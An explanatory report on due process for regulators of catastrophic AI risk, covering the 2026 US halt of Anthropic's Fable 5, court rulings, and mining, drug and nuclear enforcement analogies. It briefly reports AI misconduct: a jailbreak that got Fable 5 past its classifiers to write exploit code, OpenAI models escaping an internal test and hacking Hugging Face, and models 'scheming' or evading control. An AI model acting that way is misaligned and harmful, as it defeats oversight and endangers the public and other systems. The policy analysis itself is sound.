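# Does strong due process help or hinder enforcement against catastrophic AI risk?

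## What is due process, and why is it disputed for a body that guards against AI catastrophe?

Due process is the set of procedural rights that a party has when an authority takes official action against it: notice, reasons, access to the evidence, a hearing, an impartial decider and review. By 1868, when the United States adopted the Fourteenth Amendment and its due process clause, American courts already took the phrase to guarantee notice, an opportunity to be heard and a neutral decider (usually a jury), according to the legal scholar Edward J. Eberle. *Fair Hearing* (Yeazell, 1986) observed that, a century later, many institutions had adopted the idea that someone about to suffer from a decision has a right to know why and to respond, even though no constitution required them to.

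Due process still allows the authority to act. According to Justia's *Procedural Due Process Civil*, a commentary on the US Constitution, the rules protect people from a mistaken or unjustified loss of life, liberty or property, not from every loss. A government may close a factory, for example, but it must take some care to avoid closing the wrong one.

Lawmakers now propose to give officials that kind of power over AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious bills in the US Congress in early December 2026 that would let the government block dangerous models. None is law. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes another bill, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut a model down in emergencies such as a loss of control. The bills usually target frontier models,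 which are at or near the limit of current capability. Several define these as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In June 2026 the Commerce Department had already used existing export controls to temporarily block access to two new models from the AI company Anthropic.

### One order, taken apart

Suppose a company, Norvane, sells access to a frontier model called Kestrel. An outside tester finds that a sequence of instructions makes Kestrel break into a replica of a power grid's control system and switch it off without human guidance. An intelligence service reports that a criminal group is looking for that sequence. The regulator, the Authority, drafts an order to suspend Kestrel for all users.

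Notice means that Norvane learns of the order, and of the conduct behind it, in time to respond. Norvane also needs reasons specific enough to answer. It can't answer "Kestrel endangers national security", but if told "Kestrel can attack grid controllers unaided, and your March filter does not stop it", it may be able to reply that it replaced the filter last week. To test the claim, Norvane needs access to the evidence, here the tester's transcripts and the set-up of the replica. Sharing the intelligence report is harder because it could expose an informant. If the decider reads the report but Norvane sees only a summary or nothing at all, lawyers call the report closed evidence.

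A hearing is Norvane's chance to answer. It can be an exchange of letters, a two-hour call between engineers, or something close to a trial. Henry Friendly, a federal appeals judge, drew up a list of hearing elements in 1975 that leans towards a trial. In Ballotpedia's version, the party may call witnesses, cross-examine the other side's witnesses, have a lawyer, and expect a decision based only on the evidence presented. Norvane might use such a hearing to show that the replica ran with a factory password that no real grid uses. Whether that helps depends on who decides the case. An impartial decider has no stake in the outcome and did not write the order, which rules out the Authority's own head of enforcement.

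The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is unclear. Either the Authority must show that Kestrel is dangerous, or Norvane must show that it is safe. The standard of proof determines how strong the evidence must be before the Authority may act, from reasonable suspicion through "more likely than not" to near certainty. The Authority can err by stopping a model that was safe enough (a wrongful halt) or by leaving a dangerous one running (a missed danger). With the same evidence, a stricter standard leads to fewer wrongful halts but more missed dangers. Much of the dispute over due process is about this tradeoff, although a good hearing can also bring out new evidence and so reduce both errors.

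On appeal, a court or a second panel reviews the order, either afresh or only to check that the Authority kept within its powers. A stay suspends the order while the dispute goes on. In some legal systems an appeal triggers a stay automatically, and in others Norvane has to persuade a court to grant one.

No party gets all of this every time. What is unfair in one situation may be fair in another, as Justia's *Procedural Due Process* summarises the US case law. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of the lawsuits that American limits on AI would face, set out the three things that courts weigh:

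- how important the private interest is;
- how likely a mistaken decision is under the procedure in use, and how much extra safeguards would help;
- how important the state's interest is, and what burden the extra safeguards would put on it.

Norvane's private interest is the commercial value of Kestrel. The public interest in a working power grid is far larger, but the risk of error still matters. If a two-hour call would reveal the factory password, the Authority has little excuse for skipping that safeguard.

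Under US law a party can demand due process only for something to which it already has a legitimate claim, so a company whose running model is shut down has a stronger case than one still waiting for permission to train. Mark and Scher therefore regard the due process risk to a licensing scheme as negligible, as long as the law makes clear when the company's entitlement begins. They add that licences that lapse unless renewed create less of an entitlement than indefinite ones. The risk is greater for an order against a model already in use.

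### Hear first, halt first, and the stay

Two design choices determine whether Kestrel keeps running during the legal dispute. The first is when the hearing takes place. In a hear-first design, the order to switch Kestrel off takes effect only after Norvane has presented its case. In a halt-first design, Kestrel is switched off immediately and Norvane presents its case afterwards. The hearing may be the same in both designs, with the same judge and transcripts, but its timing changes who bears the risk during the wait.

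American law contains both. The classic hear-first case is *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which New York City residents on welfare sued because officials had stopped their payments, or were about to, without prior notice or a hearing (text at Open Casebook). The Supreme Court ruled for them. It required an oral hearing before the payments stop, with an impartial decider, a right to cross-examine witnesses and a written decision that sets out the evidence (summary at A2J Clinic Library). The Court ruled similarly on licences in *Bell v. Burson*, which Mark and Scher treat as the landmark for licensing schemes. Georgia suspended the licence of any uninsured driver who had an accident and did not put up security for the possible damages, without first looking into who was at fault. The Court found that the state's interest in getting victims paid did not excuse this.

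In emergencies the Court has allowed officials to act before the people affected can challenge them. Chan Robles' *Constitution of the USA* describes a Second World War case in which officials fixed maximum rents without a hearing at any stage. Landlords could go to court once the limits were in force, and the Court held that this was enough in wartime. Even in peacetime, tax collectors may seize property first if the taxpayer gets a hearing later.

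The other choice is whether an appeal brings a stay, and it can undo the choice about the hearing.

| | Appeal brings an automatic stay | No stay unless a court grants one |
|---|---|---|
| Hear first | Kestrel runs until the hearing and then the appeal are over | Kestrel runs until the hearing is over, then stops |
| Halt first | Kestrel stops, then restarts as soon as Norvane appeals | Kestrel stops and stays off unless Norvane wins |

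With an automatic stay, a halt-first order shuts Kestrel off only for as long as Norvane's lawyers need to file a challenge. Without a stay, Norvane would have to break the law to keep the model running, and that may be expensive. Roll Call reported that under the kill switch bill, a company that failed to comply with a shutdown order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

All of these are legal rights, which are different from procedural justice, though the two are easy to confuse. Procedural justice is people's perception that an authority treated them fairly. Norvane might get every item on Judge Friendly's list and still be convinced that the panel had made up its mind a week before. Or an official might call Norvane's chief engineer an hour after a halt, explain the finding, listen, and change one condition of the order, and Norvane might think that quite fair even though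 it had hardly any rights. Research on how people react to fair treatment is therefore not automatically evidence for more appeals.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The bills define the danger fairly exactly. The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of conduct. The model must give help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. The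 definition excludes information that anyone could find elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and falls in share value.

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Their definitions are similar, and they too require a single incident. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that a federal discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act did not. A model that did a little harm in each of ten thousand places might never meet the single-incident test. A bill described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* instead lists dangers by type, including loss of control, weaponization by foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure and "scheming behavior", which in AI research usually means that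 a model hides its aims from the people in charge of it.

One legal term covers both a disaster that kills fifty people and the extinction of humanity, which is the concern of *Global Governance of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (Llerena, 2023). A procedure that seems sensible for the smaller disaster may look reckless for the larger.

The definition is also based on risk rather than actual harm. Aviation investigators can examine wreckage, but the Authority has to prove a forecast about Kestrel, under three conditions that rarely occur together elsewhere.

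The obvious concern about due process is speed. Mark and Scher see a mismatch between how slowly bureaucracies move and how fast AI is progressing. They note that governments have usually adapted to new technology after a disaster, as when the United States created its Federal Aviation Administration in response to a 1956 mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon. They warn that this may be too late with misaligned AI, meaning systems whose aims differ from what people intended. AI models can also be dangerous before they are released. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models, one of them unreleased, had got out of an internal test and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

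Second, some of the evidence may need to stay secret. The best proof that Kestrel is dangerous is the sequence of instructions that makes it dangerous, and anyone who receives that proof can use it. Norvane's defence may also depend on trade secrets about how the model works.

Once someone has published or stolen a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, no order can recall the copies. The family on welfare faced the irreversible loss in *Goldberg*, but in Kestrel's case it may fall on the public, which is an argument for halting first. That argument is incomplete, because a company that spends three months offline in a fast-moving market may not get its customers back.

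### Companies and states

As a company, Norvane is subject to the law of the countries where it does business. It can lobby, sue, or move some of its work abroad, but it cannot opt out of the legal system. An international authority would have less power over states. It would have only the powers they agreed to give it, under a treaty that each chose to join and could usually leave, and it would have no police to enforce its orders. If Kestrel ran in a government's own data centre, the order would go to that government, which might obey, stall or leave the treaty. The evidence might come from a rival's spies, and the accused state would want to know who appointed the judges.

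Due process is thus also one of the conditions on which states agree to join and stay. But it could drive them away too. Llerena argues that common safety rules spread more easily when each party can expect its competitors to comply, and a state that watched a rival litigate for two years while the rival's model kept running would have less reason to keep its own promises.

As of December 2026, no international AI authority can sanction a state or halt a model worldwide. Llerena found that international efforts were at an early stage in 2023, with the United States favouring largely non-binding cooperation. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, were still asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Since there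 is no record of hearings and appeals at such a body, the evidence has to come from national action against AI companies, of which there is little so far, and from older fields such as safety regulation, sanctions and the international courts.

### The two views

Critics of strong due process for such a body raise three objections. Hearings and appeals cause delay, and the model may keep running until they end. They invite strategic litigation, in which a rich company exercises each right to gain time, not because it expects to win. They also make leaks more likely, since every lawyer, expert and judge who sees the evidence could pass it on.

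Supporters of strong due process claim three benefits. Companies and states comply more readily with an authority that has heard their side. Decisions are more accurate because the developer often knows things about its model that the regulator does not. The regime is also more durable because courts are less likely to strike down its orders, legislators to repeal its powers, and member states to leave.

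## What happened when the US government halted two AI models without a hearing?

The closest real case to the Kestrel order happened in June 2026, when a US Commerce Department order led Anthropic to switch off its two strongest models within hours, with no hearing beforehand. Much of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in how people see the episode.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order under which AI developers may show the government a new model up to 30 days before release. The scheme is voluntary, and the law firm HSF Kramer notes that the order expressly creates no mandatory licence. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity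 work. Fable 5 went to the general public with several layers of protection, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look harmful.

Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards, known as a jailbreak. They used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report.

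The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply, but Anthropic mentions no deadline and says the order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only orally.

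Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. On 30 June the department withdrew the controls altogether, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one.

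### The letter and the rights that came with it

The Commerce Department acted through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that certain of its exports now need a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the department uses these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

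The Commerce Department cited two powers in its letter, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets it impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia. Mayer Brown, a law firm, considers both uses novel. The department had previously controlled model weights and source code, but never a model itself. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, it had told companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A bill in Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it had none. A lawyer who read the published rules on 11 June would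 have had little reason to expect the letter.

Measured against the usual list of procedural rights, Anthropic had very little:

| Right | What Anthropic had on 12 June |
|---|---|
| Notice | The letter itself, about 90 minutes before the deadline |
| Reasons | Two legal grounds, but no details of the security concern |
| Access to the evidence | An oral account, according to Anthropic |
| Hearing | None beforehand; negotiations afterwards |
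| Impartial decider | None; the department that issued the order also decided when to lift it |
| Review | A licence application or a lawsuit, with the order in force in the meantime |

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, defended the process before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. He confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said that the rules did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences but do not have to sign off on an is-informed letter, so imposing the restriction required fewer sign-offs than licensing an exception to it would have.

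Kessler would neither confirm nor deny a press report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. He said the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that "it wasn't based on a phone call." When a member asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models.

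### What the order achieved, and at what cost

The order was certainly fast. The models had been out for three days, and they were gone within hours of the letter.

The best argument for acting without a hearing comes from Anthropic's own description of the models. The company says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model behind safeguards, so a jailbreak that defeated all of them would give that ability to anyone with an account. Anthropic thinks someone will probably find such a "universal" jailbreak eventually. If a foreign intelligence service had collected attack code during a week of hearings, no later ruling could have taken the code back.

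Anthropic also obeyed, though it disagreed, and it negotiated instead of suing. This shows that a company may comply promptly with an authority that has not heard its side. But this was an easy case, because Anthropic is an American company that had already said publicly that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments.

Part of the harm came from the order's breadth. It covered foreign nationals, but Americans lost the models too, because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart. Officials could have learned this in a ten-minute call, and if they already knew it, they were using an export control to order a worldwide shutdown. One customer, a legal technology firm called Legion with staff in Canada, sued to have the order set aside, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers.

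### Was the finding right?

Accounts of the jailbreak differ on points an engineer could check. RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, relays reports that the technique gave access to Mythos 5 in a way that threatened national security, and that the White House worried that China would get hold of the model. Mayer Brown summarises press reports that mention "zero-day" vulnerabilities (flaws nobody has yet discovered) and working exploit code.

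Anthropic says the flaws were minor and already known. It gave other models the same tasks as Fable 5, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could reproduce the exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. If this account is accurate and complete, the 18-day halt was wrongful.

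Anthropic ran these tests itself, and they show only that what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5 was unremarkable. They don't show what the same method would have produced on harder targets, which is what a security official would worry about. Anthropic replies that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, and that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI's view of the old safeguards would be the most useful evidence, since Kessler named it as the place where the government assesses such risks, but Anthropic is the one reporting that view. Even a favourable view would not prove the order wrong, because very strong safeguards may still be too weak for a very dangerous model.

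Outsiders cannot settle this because the government has published neither its risk evaluation nor the evidence behind it. They also cannot tell why the department changed its mind. The new classifier may have satisfied officials, or they may have concluded that the danger had been small from the start. On the day of the withdrawal, Anthropic also promised the government computing power for its research and earlier access to new models, and it is unclear whether these promises were a condition of the withdrawal. The private talks left nothing that a third party could check, whereas even a brief written hearing would have recorded what each side claimed about the vulnerabilities.

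### How legislators and other developers reacted

Members of Congress noticed the lack of a record. Six days after the order, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked the department for its legal authority, its technical evaluations and the "evidentiary thresholds" it had applied, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), from Congressman Liccardo's office. On 3 August, seven weeks after the order, five Democratic senators sent a longer letter, available from Senator Gillibrand's office (2026). They allowed that the administration may have been responding to real security concerns, but they could not tell whether it had a procedure for companies to follow. They asked what notice a company gets, whether it can submit technical evidence, how long a decision takes and how to appeal.

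They also warned that customers who fear sudden shutdowns will turn to Chinese models, and mentioned a Chinese lab whose share price roughly doubled after the suspension. The worry is reasonable, but one share price is weak evidence for it.

Other developers also took note. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its new model GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", and the wider launch had to wait for the administration's approval in July. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out of the voluntary scheme. Someone who worries mainly about missed dangers could call OpenAI's limited release successful deterrence, since the government got more caution without issuing a second order. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has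 Created a De Facto Licensing System* objects that a president can now decide in secret, company by company, who may release what. The think tank, a frequent critic of this administration, concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

### The supply-chain-risk designation

Some observers suspected that the government was singling out Anthropic, because the Defense Department had acted against the company less than four months earlier. Anthropic sued that time, so courts have ruled on the process.

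The dispute began over a contract. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts what followed. On 24 February, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 pm on the 27th to agree or be designated a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert government systems. Just over an hour before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

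Anthropic received formal notice on 4 March, effective immediately, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company had known for months that the department disliked its contract terms. But Lin found that Anthropic had no chance to respond to the factual basis for calling it a security risk, and that it learned of that basis only through the lawsuit.

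Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. In California, Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had violated due process. The department should have told Anthropic of its concerns and let it reply, at least in writing, before the designation. Lin accepted that a real emergency can justify acting first, as when officials freeze a suspected terrorist group's money before the group can move it, but a general appeal to national security was not enough. Secrecy could not explain the lack of notice either, since the government later filed its entire record on the public docket.

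The case also includes an error that a hearing might have caught. The department's only written analysis was a four-page memo, and its main fear was that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic's staff told the court that the company could not reach or change a model once the department had installed it, and that the department tests every replacement before using it. The government did not dispute this, and Lin concluded that Anthropic could readily have cleared up the misunderstanding beforehand. However, the memo may not have been sincere. Lin also found that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, and officials with that aim would probably have gone ahead after any hearing.

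The other challenge, in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ended differently. On 8 April the court refused a stay, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. On 25 September it ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to block uses the department considered necessary (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority found no breach of the statute or the Constitution, so the due process claim failed. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a trade group that had supported Anthropic in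 court, reports that the dissent dealt entirely with the meaning of "supply chain risk", which Judge Karen Henderson would limit to deliberate subversion, and not with procedure.

Neither ruling decides whether the June order was lawful. The Commerce Department would have had a better claim to urgency than the Defense Department, because Fable 5 was already in public use, whereas the Defense Department could have declined to install the next version of Claude. Under Lin's approach, Commerce would still have had to show why it could not wait for even a written reply, but Anthropic never sued to make it do so.

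Suing would also have been slower than negotiating. The D.C. Circuit expedited the case and still took six and a half months from petition to judgment, while the talks over Fable 5 took 18 days. A right to be heard afterwards does little for a company with a halted model if the hearing takes half a year.

Lin's judgment permanently blocks one of the two designations, though MeriTalk notes that the department can still choose another supplier by lawful means. The other designation stands, so the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, since it had reversed rulings that favoured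 the executive in three major cases since 2018.

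## Do hearings and appeals let dangerous conduct continue?

An appeal adds risk only if the dangerous conduct continues while it is pending, so whether a court stays the shutdown order matters more for public safety than how long the case takes. Suppose that Kestrel, the imaginary model that can switch off a power grid, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster in each week that it runs. If it runs throughout a six-month appeal, the chance of a disaster before the ruling is about 2.6%. If it is off throughout, even a five-year appeal adds no risk, though Norvane might go out of business before the ruling.

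Workplace safety in the United States is a rough test because the country uses both arrangements. In most workplaces, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cites an employer for a hazard, such as an unguarded saw, and sets a date for fixing it. An employer who contests the citation does not have to fix the hazard while the case is open, according to the safety magazine ISHN.

Mines come under a different law and a different agency, the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA). A mine operator can also contest a citation, but must still fix the hazard by the inspector's deadline. If the operator doesn't, the inspector must issue a closure order. Watzman (2010), in *Testimony of Bruce Watzman*, drew this contrast for a House committee while defending the industry on behalf of the National Mining Association. He argued that, whatever operators' reasons for contesting so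 many citations, no miner was at risk, because the operator had corrected the hazard long before the case was heard.

The number of injuries the OSHA arrangement causes is hard to estimate. Counting deaths at workplaces with open contests would not be enough, since some deaths would come from hazards the citation never mentioned, and some employers fix the hazard while contesting the citation. But the arrangement is easy to change without touching the right to a hearing. ISHN describes a bill that would make employers correct hazards during a contest, and its supporters tried again with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Protecting America's Workers Act* (2025). A similar U.S. Senate bill, on Senator Bernie Sanders' website, has a section on correcting serious, wilful or repeated violations during a contest, with "procedures for a stay". Employers would then have to ask for the suspension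 they now get just by contesting.

Products can also stay on sale until a hearing is over. Makena was a weekly injection meant to prevent premature birth. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 2011 and required a further study to confirm that it worked, but in 2019 that study found it ineffective (BioPharma Dive). The FDA withdrew Makena and its generic versions on 6 April 2023 (FDA, 2023), two and a half years after first proposing to do so (Craven, 2023, *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*). Doctors could still prescribe the drug during that time, even though the agency's own drug centre wanted it off the market.

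The hearing took up little of this time. The maker requested it after the proposal in 2020, and it took place in October 2022, according to the FDA's announcement of the decision. About two years passed between the proposal and the hearing, and less than six months between the hearing and the decision. When the FDA ruled, it refused the maker's request to postpone the effective date. Congress had amended the withdrawal procedure in December 2022, but the changes did not apply to cases already under way, according to an FDA report on the hearing.

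The Makena case moved slowly and concerned a drug that didn't work, and nobody feared a catastrophe. A regulator facing an urgent danger would presumably have pushed harder. Still, the case is a clear example of a system that requires a hearing before the regulator can act, and the wait for that hearing caused most of the harm.

### The mine penalty backlog

Legal contests should not prolong danger in mines, because an operator contesting a citation must still fix the hazard. Mining also provides the best data on strategic litigation.

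In 2006, three accidents killed 19 coal miners, 12 of them at the Sago mine in West Virginia. Congress responded by allowing fines of up to $220,000 for "flagrant" violations, and in 2007 the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) raised its other penalties. Joseph Main, who ran MSHA at the time of his testimony, told Congress what followed in *Statement of Joseph A. Main* (2010).

| Year | Violations cited | Penalties proposed | Share of violations contested | Share of penalties contested |
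|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 128,000 | $24.9 million | 6% | 29% |
| 2006 | 140,000 | $35.1 million | 7% | 35% |
| 2007 | 145,000 | $74.5 million | 15% | 54% |
| 2008 | 174,000 | $194.2 million | 24% | 69% |
| 2009 | 175,000 | $141.2 million | 27% | 66% |

Operators mostly contested the expensive citations, as the last two columns show. Contested citations went to the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, a small tribunal that could not keep up. In 2009 operators contested 46,526 citations and only 20,393 became final. By February 2010 the backlog was about 82,000 violations and $210 million in penalties. Contested cases that ended in 2006 took an average of 374 days from citation to resolution. By 2009 the average was 587 days.

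Most of these disputes were about how serious the violation was and how negligent the operator had been. Few were about whether the operator had broken a rule, and MSHA or the Commission threw out only about 0.5% of citations. Ten corporations and the companies they controlled accounted for 39% of the contested violations in the backlog, and some operators contested every citation they received. Roberts (2010), the president of the mine workers' union, accepted that operators were entitled to due process but said that the system rewarded them for contesting citations, partly because MSHA tended to reduce the penalty when they did.

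If contesting a fine usually lowers it, a company has a good reason to contest even if it gains nothing from delay, so contesting alone isn't evidence of abuse. Watzman saw the reductions as a sign that badly trained inspectors were overstating violations, while Roberts saw them as a discount for making trouble. Both could be right, and the figures don't show which companies were stalling and which had a fair complaint about the size of their fines.

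Mine deaths fell while the backlog of contests grew. By Main's count, 52 miners died in 2008 and 35 in 2009, both record lows. This is what one would expect if operators were fixing the hazards on time, but it doesn't prove that the contests were harmless, because inspections had also increased. Main said the backlog had not affected MSHA's power to make operators fix hazards on time. He thought it had weakened deterrence, because a fine that arrives a year and a half late is less frightening.

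### The pattern that no mine ever had

In one situation, a contest worked like an automatic stay. The law lets MSHA declare that a mine has a "pattern of violations". After that, whenever an inspector finds a serious violation, all miners must leave the affected area. This is the agency's strongest tool against habitual offenders. But MSHA's own criteria counted only violations that had become final orders, so a violation did not count while it was being contested, however serious it was. Main thought some operators were contesting serious violations to delay a pattern finding. The screening criteria covered a 24-month period, and the average contest took more than 19 months.

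On 23 February 2010 Roberts warned Congress that the backlog of safety cases could lead to another Sago (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, *UMW warns of backlog in safety cases*, 2010). Six weeks later, on 5 April, 29 miners died at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia (Levine, *Coal Mine Safety and Health*, 2010). Massey had received 50 citations for serious violations the year before and had appealed at least 37 of them, according to press reports summarised in ABA Journal's *Mining Companies Stall Tougher Safety Laws with 18K Backlogged Appeals*.

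The evidence that appeals caused the miners' deaths at Upper Big Branch is fairly weak. MSHA warned the mine in 2007 that it might have a pattern of violations, and the mine avoided that designation by adopting a safety plan and reducing its violations, not by litigating. A U.S. Senate hearing was told a year after the explosion that MSHA had not given any mine the designation in 32 years, largely because of obstacles the agency had created itself. For most of those years operators contested few citations, and MSHA issued its first list of candidates only in June 2007. The contests therefore blocked a tool that MSHA had never used, and nobody knows whether using it would have saved the miners.

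In 2013 the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) changed its rule so that it could count violations still under contest when deciding whether a mine had a pattern of violations. Operators kept their right to a hearing on every citation, but requesting one no longer postponed a pattern finding. The change made the process somewhat less fair to operators. MSHA will rarely count a violation that never happened, since so few citations are found to be baseless, but a pattern finding also depends on how serious the violations were, which is what operators usually dispute.

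An AI law could easily have the same flaw. If it sets stricter penalties for repeat offenders but counts only final findings, Norvane can remain a first offender for years by appealing every finding.

### Less process, more litigation

The mining industry blamed the backlog on a loss of process. Until about 2007, an operator who disagreed with a citation could ask for an informal conference with a specially trained inspector, who could revise the citation before MSHA set the fine. Watzman says few minor violations reached a judge under this system. Then MSHA, under pressure to complete its required inspections, sent those inspectors back into the field. It stopped scheduling conferences for most of 2007 and formally suspended most of them in February 2008. When it brought them back in March 2009, an operator had to file a formal contest first, and a judge then had to approve even a settlement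 reached in an afternoon.

Main largely agreed about the effect. He said the 2009 version had added significantly to the Commission's caseload, and he promised to return to holding conferences before the fine. Higher fines also played a part, and the two explanations are hard to separate because the fines rose in the same year that the conferences stopped. A lawyer for the US Chamber of Commerce later warned Congress that higher OSHA fines could overload the system with contests in the same way, according to Safety+Health's *Subcommittee hosts hearing on OSHA penalties*. The mine figures suggest this was a reasonable worry. Legislators who multiply fines should expect more appeals and pay for more judges.

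Money alone did not clear the backlog quickly. SEJ's *Obama Push To Cut Backlog of Mine-Safety Citations Is Backfiring* reports that the government spent $23 million on reform after the explosion, but the number of unresolved cases rose from 16,600 to 18,100. The Commission was already falling behind in 2006, when operators contested only 7% of violations and it finished about six cases for every ten it received. The later backlog included cases that both sides had already settled and that only needed a signature.

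### The reactor that the regulator did not shut down

The possibility of an appeal can also cause delay, if officials hesitate to issue an order because they might have to defend it. The best-documented example is Davis-Besse, a nuclear power station in Ohio.

In early 2001 inspectors at another American plant found cracks in the metal nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. If a crack ran all the way round a nozzle, the pressure inside could blow the nozzle out and let the cooling water escape. In August the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. Inspecting the nozzles required shutting down the reactor. By mid-November Davis-Besse was the only one of the 12 most vulnerable plants that had neither agreed to meet the deadline nor obtained an extension. Its owner, FirstEnergy,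 wanted to wait for a refuelling stop at the end of March. Inspections had already found cracks at all six other reactors of the same make.

NRC staff drafted a shutdown order, and the agency's lawyers had no objection. The order went to the commissioners on 21 November. A week later FirstEnergy offered to shut the reactor down on 16 February, run it slightly cooler until then and take a few other precautions. At a staff meeting, three people still voted for the order. The manager then asked instead whether a nozzle was likely to fail before 16 February, and everyone agreed it was not. The NRC accepted the offer and never issued the order.

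After the February shutdown, workers repairing the nozzles found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid. Leaking acid had eaten through six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining, which had bulged and showed signs of cracking. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the audit office of Congress, called it the most serious safety issue at an American nuclear plant since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. If the lining and the backup systems had both failed, the core would probably have melted.

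The NRC's Office of the Inspector General (2002) investigated why the agency held back. Its report, *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, found that the NRC "appears to have informally established an unreasonably high burden" by demanding absolute proof of a safety problem, even though the law let it act whenever it lacked "reasonable assurance" that a plant was safe. GAO called this a Catch-22, since the NRC wanted irrefutable proof of a leak before it would shut the plant, but could get that proof only by shutting the plant and looking.

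One senior official linked this caution to the courts. He told the investigators that litigation was very burdensome, so the agency tried to make sure it would win and was reluctant to act when the issues were unclear. In this case, the company probably would not have gone to court. FirstEnergy's president said he had told the NRC's reactor chief that the company would stop before the deadline if NRC staff remained unconvinced, and that a phone call would be enough. The reactor chief confirmed that the company had offered to stop without an order.

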